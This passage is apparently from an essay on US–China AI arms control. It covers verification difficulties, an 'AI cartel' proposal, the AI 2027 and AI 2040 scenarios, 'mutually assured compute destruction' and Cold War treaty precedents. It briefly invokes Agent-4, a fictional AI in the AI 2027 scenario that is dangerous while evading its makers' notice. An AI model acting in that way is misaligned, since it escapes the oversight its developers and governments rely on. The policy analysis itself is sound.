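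A Townhall columnist who supports a deal on AI reminded a Chinese counterpart in Beijing how long nuclear coordination with Moscow had taken after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." If Chinese officials generally see arms control as something that a losing superpower signs, shared danger will not be enough to bring them to an agreement.

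Checking compliance is harder for AI than it was for missiles. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology is confined to a small part of the economy and needs facilities that outsiders can see, whereas AI's civilian and military uses share the same economy and often look identical. A data centre could be training a model to design drugs or to break into power grids, and an inspector could tell which only by looking at things that both companies and armies want to keep secret. Inspections strict enough to work would expose so much that neither state would accept them.

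Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, rather than controlling AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems recognisable. Companies would join because governments would pay more for compliant products and shut non-compliant companies out of valuable markets. The proposal is clever and might reduce mistakes like the one over the Chinese ship. It would do little about Agent-4, because watermarks on weapons would not have alerted Beijing or Washington to a system that is dangerous while it does ordinary research inside the company that made it.

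The contributors to that volume also disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the dangerous one, and that a quicker and more transparent race might be safer because everyone would know where they stood. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks that haste makes companies and governments cut corners. The race in *AI 2027* is fast and secret, so it has the haste that worries Brundage without the transparency that Kreps thinks might make a fast race safer.

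When AI Futures Project began its next scenario, it wanted America and China to agree to pause before either had an AI that could code better than any human. Writing out the steps, the team realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying it, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, which they called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American effort on Covid vaccines. They say this changed what they want governments to do first.

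The admission also affects *AI 2027*. In the Slowdown ending, diplomats consider an international inspectorate in December 2027 but drop it, mainly because the President would rather win. Even if the President had been willing, the inspectors would have lacked the tools they needed. The failure of diplomacy is therefore more plausible than the story's critics allow, though the story doesn't give this reason for it.

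In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar verification problem by limiting what they could count from space. Their agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. An early AI treaty could likewise limit large data centres. By August 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, however, neither a freeze on new chips nor the loss of Taiwan's factories would slow OpenBrain much. A useful treaty would have to cover research, which satellites cannot photograph.

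Even long-established verification methods leave room for dispute. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) describes an American accusation that China had secretly conducted low-yield nuclear tests. China denied it, and the international body that monitors testing could not substantiate it. That body was set up to detect explosions, whereas inspectors of an AI pause would be looking for a training run that could be mistaken for ordinary computing.

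### The treaty in AI 2040

The next scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the scenario a wish list.

Governments play a much larger role in the plan than in *AI 2027*. They can see how every company trains its AI, and nearly all the world's computing power is open to inspection. Each superpower can also destroy the other's compute, knowing it would lose its own in return, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. There are Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, within the rival's reach. Disputes go to the national leaders. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release, and American regulators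 want to ban it. The President calls Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America accepts one too.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan explains in detail how each country could ruin the other but says little about how they would settle disagreements before that point. Agreements between states normally replace raw bargaining power with rules, as the World Trade Organization tries to do for trade. The plan instead bans practices that most nations think unsafe, weighting each nation's opinion by its bargaining power. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In reply, the scenario's side accepts that nations would have to muddle through case by case, but maintains that open research and mutual vulnerability would still be a great improvement on the present, and offers to adopt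 any better structure that anyone proposes.

The essay also questions whether Beijing would want the deal. It estimates that America leads in AI models by about eight months, but lists many areas where China leads, including batteries, electricity, drones and industrial robots. A government that sees itself as rising may not believe it needs an extraordinarily intrusive treaty to survive. The scenario's defender agrees that this would weaken the case, but adds that if China caught up, America would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does. That is consistent with *AI 2027*, in which Beijing wants a treaty and Washington doesn't. It also means the two governments may never want a treaty at the same time.

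In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the plan for treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with governments of their own. He also thinks that vulnerable data centres would invite attack. Unlike missiles on submarines, they would not survive a first strike, so in a false alarm each side would be tempted to use its advantage before losing it. A reader of the project's announcement objected that a government which believed in superintelligence would probably take over the companies, a possibility the plan leaves out.

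*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* already includes some of these risks. It lists seven ways the plan could fail, beginning with the collapse of the first treaty. It says slow progress on verification would make everything riskier, more frantic and more expensive, but still describes the plan as the best course available.

The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radars can detect a launch and both sides know it, and that no one would have an equivalent for AI. A decision to destroy a rival's compute would rest on a panel of experts who often disagree, and the rival might suspect another motive. China's economy depends less on AI chips, so in some circumstances China might gain by destroying everyone's.

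The history of arms control suggests that the missing procedures are worth having. The 1972 agreements created a commission in which American and Soviet officials could raise suspected violations in private. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defence did not allow one. Washington protested for six years before Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, and neither side left the treaty over it. The two governments in *AI 2040* have slowed AI down enough to have time for a dispute of that length, but *AI 2027* ends less than six years after the theft of Agent-2.
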